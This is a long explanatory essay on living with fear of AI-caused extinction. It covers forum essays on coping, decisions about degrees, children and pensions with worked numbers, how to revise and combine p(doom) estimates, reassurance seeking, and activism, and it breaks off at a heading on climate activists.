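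*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), by the same author as the *Slow Guide*, reviews several of these essays and suggests that looking for outs may push people towards complete plans for victory. A Magic player who read a draft confirmed that playing to his outs might mean relying on a 10 per cent chance followed by a separate 30 per cent chance, or 3 per cent in all. Much useful work on AI is more modest. Talking to governments and building better tools for understanding how AI systems work inside would both help with many possible solutions without completing any of them. One commenter compared this to tidying up a computer program when you don't know where the bugs are. The *Slow Guide* calls it "creating space for miracles", which means preparing so that somebody can take advantage if humanity gets lucky.

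### Does talk of dignity demoralise people?

Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" essay discouraged some readers. In one of the first replies, a reader said his framing amounted to giving up, whatever the odds were. Another wrote that the essay had brought them to tears and asked how to cope with the idea of being doomed. Ladish reported that a leading researcher had lost motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail.

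Others found the essay a relief. One reader compared giving up the pretence that a plan has to work to noticing one's feet on the ground, and found it easier to be creative afterwards. Another argued that people who get used to the likelihood of death while the danger is still distant will be less likely to panic when it is close, and so better able to use a last-minute opportunity. A commenter who liked both essays had needed a period of mourning, which peaked in October 2017, but did not want to mourn while doing everyday tasks. Someone like this might use Yudkowsky's framing to face a bad forecast and Ladish's for daily work.

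No study has compared the two framings with each other or with using neither. The evidence consists of reports from people who chose to comment on a forum, and it is hard to tell whether the phrase upset them or the forecast did, since reading that everyone you love will soon die is distressing under any framing. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was bad for him and somewhat confident that "playing to your outs" was useful for him and people like him. He was not very confident that "playing to your outs" would be better for people in general.

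The 60-second summary recommends that everyone try thinking in terms of dignity for an hour or two and drop it if it harms them. For most people there is little risk in trying, since both framings lead to much the same work. Someone who is depressed or has thoughts of suicide should skip it, because repeating a slogan about dying is bad for them.

"Death with dignity" and "playing to your outs" may also be more similar than they look. *A collection of approaches* expresses doubt that many people can be motivated by the hope of success while thinking it very unlikely. Those who seem to manage it may have adopted the reachable goal of playing to their outs as well as possible, which would amount to aiming for dignity.

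### Carrying on without a slogan

A forum writer known as TurnTrout answered Yudkowsky by assuming that the forecast was right and asking why that should make anyone miserable. He argued that feelings are not beliefs, so a person can expect the worst and still feel strong. Under the heading "Against retreat", he imagined that ten years remained and that people responded by going home to their families and taking whatever job they liked. He thought this was an awful plan for those who work directly on the problem, because nobody would be left to use an unexpected breakthrough if one came. He added that good preparation looks much the same in a hopeful world and a doomed one. In both it makes sense to train researchers, build good organisations, learn to think more clearly and have close friends, so people who would do all this anyway don't need a special reason to continue.

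He also thought that aiming for dignity could make people try less hard. Suppose your mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault and you are not a burglar. If someone tells you to make a dignified attempt but not to expect the door to open, you might settle for a decent effort. If you are determined to get her out, you will keep looking for a way in, even knowing you will probably fail.

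*A collection of approaches* replies that this happens only to people who are bad at making dignified plans. When the writer's wife had cancer, he did many things so that, if she died, he would never think of something he hadn't tried that might have helped. She recovered. He can't decide whether his motive was closer to Yudkowsky's or to TurnTrout's, which suggests that the difference may not matter much for a conscientious person. He is also wary of TurnTrout's pep talk, because defying the odds can be a way to avoid grieving about them.

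The argument against retreat is convincing only for people who have something to contribute. A nurse who stops reading about AI and spends the time with her children gives up very little chance of saving the world. Even a researcher may do better to stop for a while, since six months away sets the work back less than leaving the field for good. TurnTrout himself tells readers not to guilt themselves into working longer hours. Essays on everyday well-being cover how to live in the meantime in more detail.

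Luisa Rodriguez described a gentler approach when she interviewed Greenberg in June 2026. She would be very surprised if there were no chance of success. There may be worlds where humanity was always doomed and worlds where AI was never a serious danger, and she can't help in either. So she acts as if she lives in a world where people's efforts make a difference, and finds meaning in playing a part. She feels sad about the worlds where she could have done nothing, and lets them go.

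Her reasoning is the same as in the calculation with open worlds, but she isn't trying to maximise a score or find a winning card. Her version leaves more room for grief than Ladish's card game. It avoids the self-deception that Yudkowsky warned about as long as she uses it only to decide how to help. It would be a bad guide to whether to save for retirement, because that decision also depends on the worlds where AI was never a danger.

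Greenberg answered that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident, and that anyone who isn't certain has something to hope for and work on. He offered the example of a patient who is probably dying, accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. Therapists also use this kind of acceptance, which does not mean resignation. He is right that hope does not require a high probability of success. But someone who puts their own chance of making a difference at one in a billion isn't certain of doom either, and could reasonably decide to do something else with their life.

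## Advice on living well while believing the odds are bad

People who expect the worst from AI and can do little to prevent it still have to decide whether to finish a degree, pay into a pension or have a child. Several people have written forum posts for readers in this position about how to live a decent life, without debating whether their forecast is right.

### Two essays on being okay

In early 2023 Duncan Sabien and Gretta Duleba wrote companion essays for people who already believe in doom. Sabien's *A Way to Be Okay* is about how people define success. If they judge themselves by whether humanity survives, their self-respect depends on something they barely influence. Sabien suggests that they instead think of themselves as people who do the best they can with what they have, and count doing so as victory. Extinction would still be an enormous tragedy, but it "can't quite cut at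 the core of you", as Sabien writes in a line that Scammell and DivineMango quote.

Like Yudkowsky's idea of dignity, this advice replaces survival with a goal people can reach. It relieves the sense of having failed, but does little for a mother who is afraid for her children and doesn't care how anyone will judge her. It could also make things worse for people who feel guilty whenever they rest, because nobody can be sure of having done their best. Nate Soares, whose series *Replacing Guilt* is on the same list of resources, starts from the opposite standard, that only outcomes count. He still concludes that people who have learned from their mistakes have no reason to torment themselves.

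In *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), Duleba, who helps people with relationship and sex problems and has three children, advises readers to separate what they can control from what they can't, and to grieve deliberately for what they can't. She pictures the future she used to expect and what she loved about it, then reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction. She compares it with the world she now believes in, noticing the losses and the occasional relief. She lets the rage and despair build until they subside, then drinks some water, rests and gets on with her day. She expects to do this many times.

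The rest of her advice is about daily life. She suggests that people pick achievable goals, even ones unrelated to AI, and avoid being alone with the fear. She also suggests noticing good hours in bad years, and mixing work and play evenly instead of saving play for retirement.

One reader agreed with much of this and was still not okay. They envied their wife, who had never heard of any of it, resented the researchers and the forum, and were thinking of leaving the forum for good.

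### Yudkowsky's "unteachable" methods

In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky describes three habits that keep him steady. He wrote the post in late 2025 because Raymond Arnold, another forum member, asked him to, though he doubted it would help anyone.

His oldest habit is a writer's distaste for cliché. A character who goes mad as the world ends is predictable, and an intelligent character would gain nothing by turning distress into dramatic bad decisions, so he refuses to act that way. He also refuses to make the end of the world a story about himself. As a teenager he tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI, which he now considers a mistake. He worked out what he had got wrong and changed his policies, but he didn't centre his life on remorse, because he had the danger itself to work on.

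Finally, he decides to stay sane. He compares this to a trick he uses on rare mornings to get out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't lying to himself about how likely he is to get up. He thinks some breakdowns start in a similar way, when people keep telling themselves that anyone in their situation would fall apart and later act out what they imagined.

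He doesn't extend this to pain. A hand on a hot stove hurts no matter what the person expects, and he thinks some suffering is just as direct. He also doesn't think clear thinking can fix every problem in the brain, and he would rather people take a medication that works.

Arnold had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about AI risk and found it useful to hear that he could choose not to. Another reader, who wasn't planning to go insane but was very anxious about everyone dying, found nothing in the post that addressed this anxiety. This reader had once had trouble sleeping, but slept fine after a girlfriend pointed out the likely cause and the reader stopped reading *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, at bedtime.

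Kaj Sotala, a forum writer, argued that knowing what to avoid isn't enough, because someone who found meaning in leaving a mark on a lasting world may have no idea what a sane response to its end would be. The reply he got was that staying still and dying quietly is already a better plan than going crazy, and that he could replace it whenever he thought of something better. That offers little to someone asking what to live for. Duleba's advice to look for a reason for living that is available this week is more useful.

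### Does a grim belief require suffering?

Sabien, Duleba and Yudkowsky all claim that believing the odds are bad does not by itself require constant suffering. This claim depends partly on what beliefs and feelings are, and partly on what people can do about their feelings.

A probability does not determine how a person should feel, as TurnTrout argued in his answer to "death with dignity". Yudkowsky's older essay *Feeling Rational* seems to disagree, since it defends sorrow as a rational response to terrible events. But grief can be appropriate without being constant, and a widow can enjoy her granddaughter's birthday without misjudging how bad her husband's death was.

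Constant fear doesn't help. Another forum writer, Valentine, argues that the body's emergency response is meant for dangers that call for action within minutes, and that people who are frantic about anything slower are living in "a mental hallucination". That goes too far, because a slow danger can be real. Fear may also prompt someone to write to a politician or enrol on a course, though it doesn't have to last all night to do that.

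It is harder to say whether people can make themselves suffer less. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares its author's situation to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone he loves has the illness and so does he. He refuses to distort his beliefs or stop thinking about the subject in order to feel better. Instead he lets the feelings stay while he enjoys meals, music and time with his baby daughter, and he finds that they fade more often when he doesn't fight them. Others go further and say that the pain is unnecessary and that meditation can remove it. None of them can promise this to a particular frightened person, and telling her that she doesn't have to feel this way may not help, even if it's true.

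Some people suspect that anyone who is calm about extinction hasn't taken it in. One of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that people can stay calm by treating unwelcome information with contempt, and so miss things they need to know. People can also accept the arguments for a long time without feeling much. *Feelings about the end of the world* mentions someone for whom the risk only "clicked" after a conversation with a person in a similar family situation. But that conversation seems to have made the danger more vivid rather than more probable, so strong feeling isn't a reliable sign of understanding either.

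Calm people have understood the bad news if they can state the case for doom fairly and change their plans when the evidence changes. Carrying on much as before doesn't prove disbelief. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on why people who expect catastrophe save and spend like everyone else, cites research which found that people who learn they are dying change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical costs.

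### Degrees and children

Parv Mahajan wrote *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (2025) a few weeks before his birthday. Over one semester he had watched the chatbot Claude go from not understanding his homework to solving it easily. He could no longer justify the time he spent in lectures, so he stopped going and spent most of his days in a research building. For many months he would look at a leaf or a building and cry because it might all end. He still mourns, but he cries less and spends hours with friends, and people tell him he looks happier.

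A 51-year-old professor replied that Mahajan should keep going to lectures, though he could choose which ones. The professor warned that students who read advanced material without working through the problem sets can mistake familiarity for understanding. The professor also thought it extremely likely that Mahajan would live to see his forties and well beyond, and another reader asked for a number. *You will be OK*, which seems to be the professor's longer answer, predicts that capable and caring people will be needed for at least several decades. That forecast reassures only readers who share it, but the advice about problem sets doesn't depend on it, because someone who expects to have three years for useful research needs to understand the mathematics in the first year.

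A 15-year-old asked whether to prepare for exams that might be irrelevant in five years. On almost any forecast, the answer is yes. Revision takes only a few months, and a teenager who fails the exams will have fewer options if the world lasts longer than expected.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *AI practical advice for the worried* (2023) that, as a general rule, a normal life is worth living even for people who think doom is likely and soon. He reasons that nobody knows when doom would come, and that people who burn out or go broke can't help if an opportunity arises. He also thinks living only for fun feels empty within a year or so. He has since said that he no longer endorses every detail and that the post needs updating. A reader added that stalled AI progress, one of the futures the post considers plausible, has become much harder to believe in.

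Mowshowitz also says yes to having children, because he would much rather exist for a while than never exist. Several commenters disagreed. One would love to have children, but not ones who die young, and another feared creating someone who might suffer something worse than death. The *Slow Guide* is by a father who doesn't know whether his daughter will reach adolescence. His wife wrote to the baby that they could at least offer her a good childhood and "a house filled with love".

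People who agree on p(doom) can still disagree about whether to have children. Two people who both see a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe before a child turns twenty may differ on whether twenty good years would justify the risk of an early death. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, since a couple in their late thirties may not be able to have children by the time it arrives.

### A pension in numbers

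The value of saving is easier to calculate. Suppose a woman of 35 has $10,000 to spare. If she spends it this year on a long trip with her sisters, she benefits whether or not the world survives. If she puts it into a pension until she is 65 and it grows by 4 per cent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $32,400 in today's money, but only if the world survives until then. Assume that a dollar will be worth as much to her at 65 as it is now.

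average value of saving = $32,400 × chance of no catastrophe before she is 65

| p(doom), whatever the date | Chance of catastrophe before she is 65 | Average value of saving | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | $27,600 | Save |
| 80% | 40% | $19,500 | Save |
| 80% | 80% | $6,500 | Spend |

Saving is the better choice unless she puts the chance of catastrophe before her 65th birthday above about 69 per cent. She doesn't need a precise estimate to know whether hers is that high. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put p(doom) at 10 to 20 per cent while calling all such numbers wild guesses, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Saving is the better choice at any estimate in that range.

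The timing of the risk matters as much as its probability. In two rows of the table her p(doom) is 80 per cent, but she should save if half of that risk falls after she is 65 and spend if all of it falls before then. A degree becomes useful within a few years, so a student could reasonably finish one while putting nothing into a pension.

A pension is also less risky than it looks. Mowshowitz points out that Americans can empty a retirement account early if they pay a 10 per cent penalty plus income tax. Before income tax, the saver could take out about $13,300 after ten years. Suppose she thinks catastrophe before she turns 65 is 80 per cent likely, but that in half of those cases she would see it coming after ten years and have time to enjoy the money.

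(20% × $32,400) + (40% × $13,300) = $11,800

Saving now beats spending, even at 80 per cent.

A commenter on *You can't really bet on doom* argued that someone who sees a 95 per cent chance of the universe disappearing should still save, because she should plan for the other 5 per cent. This ignores the spending she would have given up for nothing if the universe did disappear. If the end came without warning, her pension would be worth $1,600 on average, so saving makes sense only if money will be worth more than six times as much to her at 65 as it is today. That might be true if she would otherwise be destitute.

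Betting on the catastrophe itself is a worse idea. The investor Peter Thiel argued, in an essay quoted in *How to plan for a radically uncertain future*, that apocalyptic investors lose whether or not the apocalypse comes. Someone who stakes her savings on a collapse by 2030 loses them if the economy booms until 2032, even if it collapses then. If she gets the date right, there may be nothing left to buy with her winnings.

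Most people can split their money between plans, and the first thousand dollars spent on enjoying life probably does more good than the tenth thousand. A contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a discussion on the EA Forum, compared coming to expect powerful AI about twenty years sooner to receiving a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling, found that antidepressants helped, and still save for retirement, but they spend more freely and throw more parties.

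### Who can use the advice

Much of this advice is easier to follow for people who are already secure. A 34-year-old who told Mowshowitz's readers about saving less and starting long-held plans sooner also mentioned having a very healthy asset base. The 35-year-old who wrote the *Slow Guide* replied to Mahajan that he was glad not to be 20, because he had found some footing before the world became so disorienting. Someone living from one pay cheque to the next can't move much spending forward, and a teenager has no career to fall back on.

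What helps also depends on temperament. Yudkowsky expects almost nobody to be able to copy his methods. One of Duleba's readers said that acceptance can take a single step, but only after intensive effort. A 21-year-old who recovered from depression through meditation and coaching warned Mahajan against learning calm from Yudkowsky, who, in the 21-year-old's view, lacks the skill and doesn't know it. Readers with no talent for either approach may do better to start with something simple, such as changing what they read at bedtime.

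The evidence for all these methods is personal testimony. One honest account from someone who expects catastrophe and isn't constantly miserable shows that such a life is possible, but not how many people could manage it or what made the difference. One person who replied to Mahajan credited therapy, a loving partner and keeping busy. Another spent nearly a year burned out and weeping at night, but three years after the fear began was calm and working on AI safety. Time alone may have helped them both. A third, about to turn 22, had tried to escape the fear through relationships and had just had their most depressing Christmas yet. People who leave the forum because they can't bear it rarely come back to report how they are, so the published accounts probably make recovery look more common than it is.

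The essays can also upset people who are less pessimistic than the writers. One sympathetic reader, who thought superintelligent AI might come soon but wasn't convinced that it would kill everyone, felt that advice on staying sane as the world ends treated doom as settled. The reader found this demotivating and wanted to believe that the odds could still change. Duleba says her essay is only for people who are already frightened, but someone who sees several respected writers explain how to live with doom may take this as evidence that doom is likely. Mowshowitz tells readers not to adopt his forecast or anyone else's, and to work out their own view before losing sleep over the subject.

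## Revising one's own estimate of doom

People frightened of AI often take their p(doom) from someone else, such as the writer of a gloomy essay or a researcher in the news. If they examine the number, they may find that it is too high, and some hope that lowering it will also reduce their fear.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10 per cent. His estimate reached millions of people, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed. Among researchers, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but the public took it as a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had said the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

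### What the number refers to

A p(doom) means little unless the person giving it says what would happen and by when. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made experts' vague forecasts testable by tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because nobody would be left to check them. But specifying the outcome and the date at least keeps people from comparing answers to different questions.

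People often change the outcome or the deadline of an estimate when they repeat it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives this as a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", about six years sooner, although she was arguing against trusting the figure. Someone who looks up the original wording may find that the claim was vaguer, or the deadline later, than in the version that frightened them.

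### Where it came from

Suppose a librarian reads one persuasive essay and comes away 90 per cent sure that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Rereading the essay doesn't give her a second source, and ten posts by people it also convinced add little evidence.

In her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything*, the researcher Katja Grace advises people to make their own guess independently before combining it with other people's. Otherwise, many people may end up deferring to others who were themselves deferring. She also thinks people can more easily care about a problem and find something useful to do when they understand why it is a problem. Although she doesn't give comfort as a reason, listeners most often told her that the talk had made them feel able to think about the question for themselves, which could matter to someone who feels helpless.

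Grace splits the argument for doom into parts and guesses at each. One part concerns how much of the thinking done by AI will serve the AI's own goals. She guesses that AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, will be able to spend 50 per cent of their thinking on goals of their own. She also guesses that they will capture 20 per cent of the thinking done by AI systems that are only tools. If half of all AI thinking happens in agents, the total is:

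(50% × 50%) + (50% × 20%) = 35%

A listener who thinks agents will capture none of the tools' thinking gets 25 per cent instead. Either way, she has to guess how many of those goals are bad for people and how much thinking will go towards good futures. Her estimate is rough, but she can see which guesses it depends on.

The librarian may also find a weak step in her reasoning. Some people argue that AI will probably have bad goals because there are so many possible goals and most are bad. Grace replies that there are also countless ways to arrange metal, yet people manage to build cars. If the librarian's 90 per cent rested on that argument, she should lower it.

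She should then look for the answer to Grace's reply. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes arguments about AI as coming in layers, starting with the objections that first occur to people, then the standard replies, then the answers to those replies, and so on. Gowers, a mathematician, used to argue that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone, and he now counts that among the first-layer objections. If the librarian calms herself with an argument like this, the calm may last only until she reads the standard reply.

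### What forecasters said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a panel of AI experts' estimates, from May and June 2026, of how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of everyone alive dies within five years. In September, the institute asked four leading AI models about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population.

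| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best AI model matched top human forecasters on the institute's standard test in July. This is a reason to take AI models' answers seriously, but no forecaster, human or machine, has a track record on catastrophes of this size.

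Sudden extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster can't think it more likely than the broader category. A future in which people survive but lose control of their affairs would not count. In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in the field included that outcome when they asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25. One attendee put extinction alone below 10 per cent. People who think the risk is tiny seldom go to such a summit, so the median is probably higher than it would be among AI experts in general.

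Headlines about "catastrophe" can refer to something much smaller than extinction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the panel's definition included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. A frightened reader who doesn't know this could take the finding to mean a 10 per cent chance of extinction in each area. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, but only a 2 per cent chance of the catastrophe in the table, which is the death of 10 per cent of humanity (more than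 800 million people).

Older estimates also vary widely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5 per cent for something like human extinction, though one of the question's four wordings produced 10 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried experts put existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12 per cent. This gap between informed people, a factor of more than 150, is a reason not to hold any single number very firmly.

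Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are separate from these figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence. In late 2026, several other groups moved their dates earlier. Someone who reads that a group now expects such AI three years sooner has learned when the danger might begin, but not how likely it is to kill her.

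The panel's experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. They answered before the late-2026 changes, and an expert who has since come to expect rapid progress might now give a higher probability of catastrophe.

### Combining estimates that disagree

Once she has looked around, the librarian has three estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100: 90 per cent from the essay, 10 per cent from a researcher and 1 per cent from a sceptic. The simplest way to combine them is to take the plain average:

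(90% + 10% + 1%) ÷ 3 ≈ 34%

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. She divides each chance of extinction by the chance of survival, which gives odds of 9, 1/9 and 1/99. She multiplies the three together, takes the cube root and turns the result back into a probability:

∛(9 × 1/9 × 1/99) ≈ 0.216

0.216 ÷ (1 + 0.216) ≈ 18%

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average with an example of two experts. If one says 1 per cent and the other says 10, the geometric mean of their odds gives about 3.2 per cent, while the plain average gives 5.5. The plain average makes sense for someone who thinks one of the experts is right but has no idea which. Supporters of the geometric mean reply that the plain average barely changes if an expert says one in a million instead of 1 per cent, although those estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

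*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016), a scholarly review, also covers multiplying the probabilities. The librarian would multiply the three chances of extinction, do the same with the three chances of survival, and rescale the two results to add up to 100 per cent. This treats the sources as having separate evidence, which is unlikely when they have all read much the same arguments. She could instead take the middle estimate, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its AI models.

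| Method | 90%, 10%, 1% | 99.99%, 10%, 1% | 90%, 10%, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 34% | 37% | 33% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18% | 69% | 9% |
| Multiplying and rescaling | 1% | 92% | 0.1% |
| Middle estimate | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The second column of figures replaces the essay's estimate with the 99.99 per cent that Axios attributes to the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. That one very confident estimate raises the geometric mean from 18 to 69 per cent. In the last column, a more confident sceptic's estimate halves the geometric mean. The plain average hardly changes in either case.

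The librarian should choose her method and sources before she sees the results, because choosing the method afterwards would let her justify almost any number she liked. She also has to decide whether all three sources deserve equal weight. If she thinks the essay's writer has studied the question much more closely than the sceptic has, she can count the essay twice, which raises the plain average to about 48 per cent. But she shouldn't give it extra weight just because she read it first or it frightened her most.

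Some of her plans might change at an estimate of 34 or 18 per cent. In the pension example above, saving was the better choice unless the chance of catastrophe before retirement was above about 69 per cent. She would be right to spend the money at 90 per cent if all the danger fell before then. Since both lower estimates favour saving, she doesn't need to settle which method is better to make that decision. She may still be frightened, because 18 per cent is slightly more than the chance of rolling a six, and she is thinking about the deaths of everyone she knows.

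### Whether "consider the evidence" helps

Some people find it calming to question estimates of p(doom). Shendruk writes that she thinks about how weak these estimates are every time AI doom returns to the news, and that "it helps." Her argument is a reason to distrust the estimates, but it doesn't show that the risk is lower. If nobody has good data behind a figure of 10 per cent, the true risk could be 1 per cent or 40. People who find uncertainty harder to bear than bad news may feel worse without a number.

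Greenberg, whose survey appears above, thinks reviewing the evidence is the wrong approach for many people in the field. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy for changing unhelpful thoughts and behaviours. A client might be upset because a friend hasn't texted back. The therapist helps her find the underlying thought, perhaps that the friend no longer likes her, and asks her to consider the evidence for and against it. People often feel better afterwards and think more realistically.

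Greenberg says it is "actually really unhelpful" for a therapist or sceptical friend to ask someone who works on AI risk to re-examine their estimate. The person has already thought hard about the evidence and concluded that the problem is very bad. Asking them to do it again gives them nothing new, and may suggest that the therapist or friend hasn't taken them seriously.

Greenberg is right about his audience, but not everyone who is afraid of AI has done this work. The librarian has read one essay, so considering the evidence would be new to her and could correct a real mistake. A therapist could tell whether a client has done this work by asking how she arrived at her estimate and what the best argument against it is. If she can answer both well, other CBT techniques are likely to be more useful.

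The exercise also works differently with AI. The friend will probably text back within a day or two, which will end the worry. Someone worried that AI will cause extinction by 2100 will get no such answer, so even a careful review leaves doubt.

Reviewing the evidence can also raise a person's estimate. Gowers had worried more about climate change than about AI, and he admits he resisted looking into AI risk because he was afraid of what he might have to do if he came to believe in it. He wondered whether, if he thought there was a 30 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. When he finally read up on the subject, he came to take it more seriously, though he remains very uncertain. A frightened person who accepts the first sceptic she finds might be avoiding an uncomfortable belief,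 as he was. Someone who reviews the evidence only to feel better could end up feeling worse.

None of this establishes how often a lower estimate brings relief. Shendruk describes her own experience, and Greenberg is reasoning from how the exercise works. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's p(doom) and distress before and after a review, and compare the changes with those in people who spent the same time talking about something else. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell whether any relief came from the new estimate or from the conversation.

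### When checking becomes reassurance seeking

Reassurance seeking, such as the student's nightly search for an expert who thinks everything will be fine, can look much like a careful review, since both involve reading experts and comparing their estimates.

In 2023 a woman who wrote for a living asked on the EA Forum how other people coped. She had started reading about AI because she worried that a chatbot would take her job. She soon came across warnings of extinction, and her search for less bleak opinions led her to Yudkowsky. She then spent about a month looking for an article saying that most experts expected something milder. One survey seemed reassuring, because its median estimate of the risk was around 5 per cent when prominent safety experts were giving more than 50. But she kept searching, and by the time she posted she was spending every free moment looking for estimates from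 anyone who sounded credible, which she compared to getting diagnoses from about thirty doctors.

A forum post is not enough to diagnose anyone, and she had good reasons to look for expert opinion. She knew she tended to fixate on frightening subjects, and she couldn't talk to her friends and family about this one because they thought it was ridiculous. Her account shows how someone can collect dozens of estimates and end up with no idea what to believe. Many of the people who gave those estimates were probably answering different questions, so collecting another thirty would not have solved the problem.

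Greenberg explains why checking keeps anxiety going with the example of a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend studies the weather reports before each trip and cancels if conditions look doubtful. He learns only that flying is safe when he has checked the weather and found it perfect. Likewise, someone who calms down only after finding a low p(doom) may learn that she needs to find another the next time she is afraid.

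Rodriguez raised the objection that flying is safe and AI may not be. But as she also said, following every development in AI doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg guesses that at least 97 per cent of the time, people who check the news are only reminded of a danger they already knew about.

A review is less likely to turn into reassurance seeking if it has a set end. The librarian could give herself two weekends, choose in advance a few sources that disagree, and write down her estimate, her reasons and what would change her mind. After that, a new expert estimate is a reason to reopen the question only if it comes with an argument or evidence she hasn't considered. If she still can't leave the question alone, a third weekend of reading is unlikely to help, and she would do better to talk to a therapist about the checking.

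### Thinking about it less

People can also feel better without revising their estimate. One forum member with depression and anxiety noticed having more positive emotions during periods of deliberately avoiding thinking about AI risk, though their beliefs hadn't changed. A person who puts the risk at 5 per cent but thinks about it every hour may well be more distressed than one who puts it at 50 per cent and rarely thinks about it outside work.

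The librarian could therefore stop reading about AI in the evenings before deciding between 34 and 18 per cent. She wouldn't have to persuade herself of anything, so there is less danger of her believing something because it is soothing. But if her estimate of 90 per cent came from a single essay, this would leave it uncorrected, and she might turn down a course or empty her savings because of it.

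## Activism and career change as ways to cope

Reading less about AI does not make it safer, and many campaigners recommend action instead. They believe that working against the danger also makes people less afraid of it. Some research supports this belief, but the results conflict, and nearly all of them come from studies of climate change.

### "Action is the antidote to anxiety"

A long-time volunteer with PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, tells every new volunteer that action is the antidote to anxiety. The volunteer argues that people who do something about a danger tend to feel less anxious because "you are happening to it rather than the reverse". The volunteer also tells newcomers that the usual treatments for anxiety and grief still work when the fear is of the end of the world, and that they should listen to professionals and to the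 people who love them. Anyone in a crisis, or working at a pace they can't sustain, is advised to put getting well first, because other people will carry on the work.

The volunteer's history fits the slogan only partly. From March 2023, the volunteer grew increasingly anxious for about a year while donating to AI risk organisations, helping to bring new people into AI safety and volunteering online for PauseAI. The turning point was an evening spent sobbing in the shower, after which the volunteer decided to do whatever seemed most useful, however unpleasant, and founded a local group alone in Phoenix, Arizona. The volunteer started with leafleting because even someone with social anxiety could hardly get it wrong. The volunteer expected ridicule, but almost everyone was nice, and it was fun. Later, an Arizona state representative drafted an AI safety transparency bill after a single meeting.

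The volunteer still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon, but no longer feels anxious about that. The volunteer is still anxious about talking to people and preparing presentations, and reports being "anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't". It's hard to know what eased the anxiety about dying. A year of donations and online work hadn't helped. Leafleting may mainly have cured a fear of strangers, and the volunteer also mentions doing a lot of emotional processing.

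Some respondents to Greenberg's survey felt less anxious once they began concrete work. In her summary of the survey, Rodriguez suggests that they found having agency easier to bear than passive dread. But more than half of all respondents reported anxiety or worry about the work.

### Why action might help

In Ohio State University's *A balancing act* (2024), an interview about climate anxiety, the researcher Sarah Lowe suggests that collective action connects people with others who share their values. She also thinks it can give them more hope and confidence in their abilities, particularly if they see results. Activism may also help because it leaves people less time to brood, and because working for a cause can give life meaning even when the cause is frightening. Each of these explanations predicts relief for different people.

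| What brings relief | Who should feel better | Who shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| A sense of agency | Someone who changes a politician's mind, even working alone | Someone whose campaigns keep failing |
| Company | A member of any friendly group, including a choir | Someone who donates or writes letters alone |
| Less time to brood | Anyone absorbed in a task, while it lasts | Someone whose task is to read about extinction |
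| Meaning | Someone who believes in the cause, win or lose | Someone who joined only to calm down |

Meaning could also improve a person's life without reducing the fear, so a study that measured only anxiety would miss the benefit.

### What surveys of climate activists show

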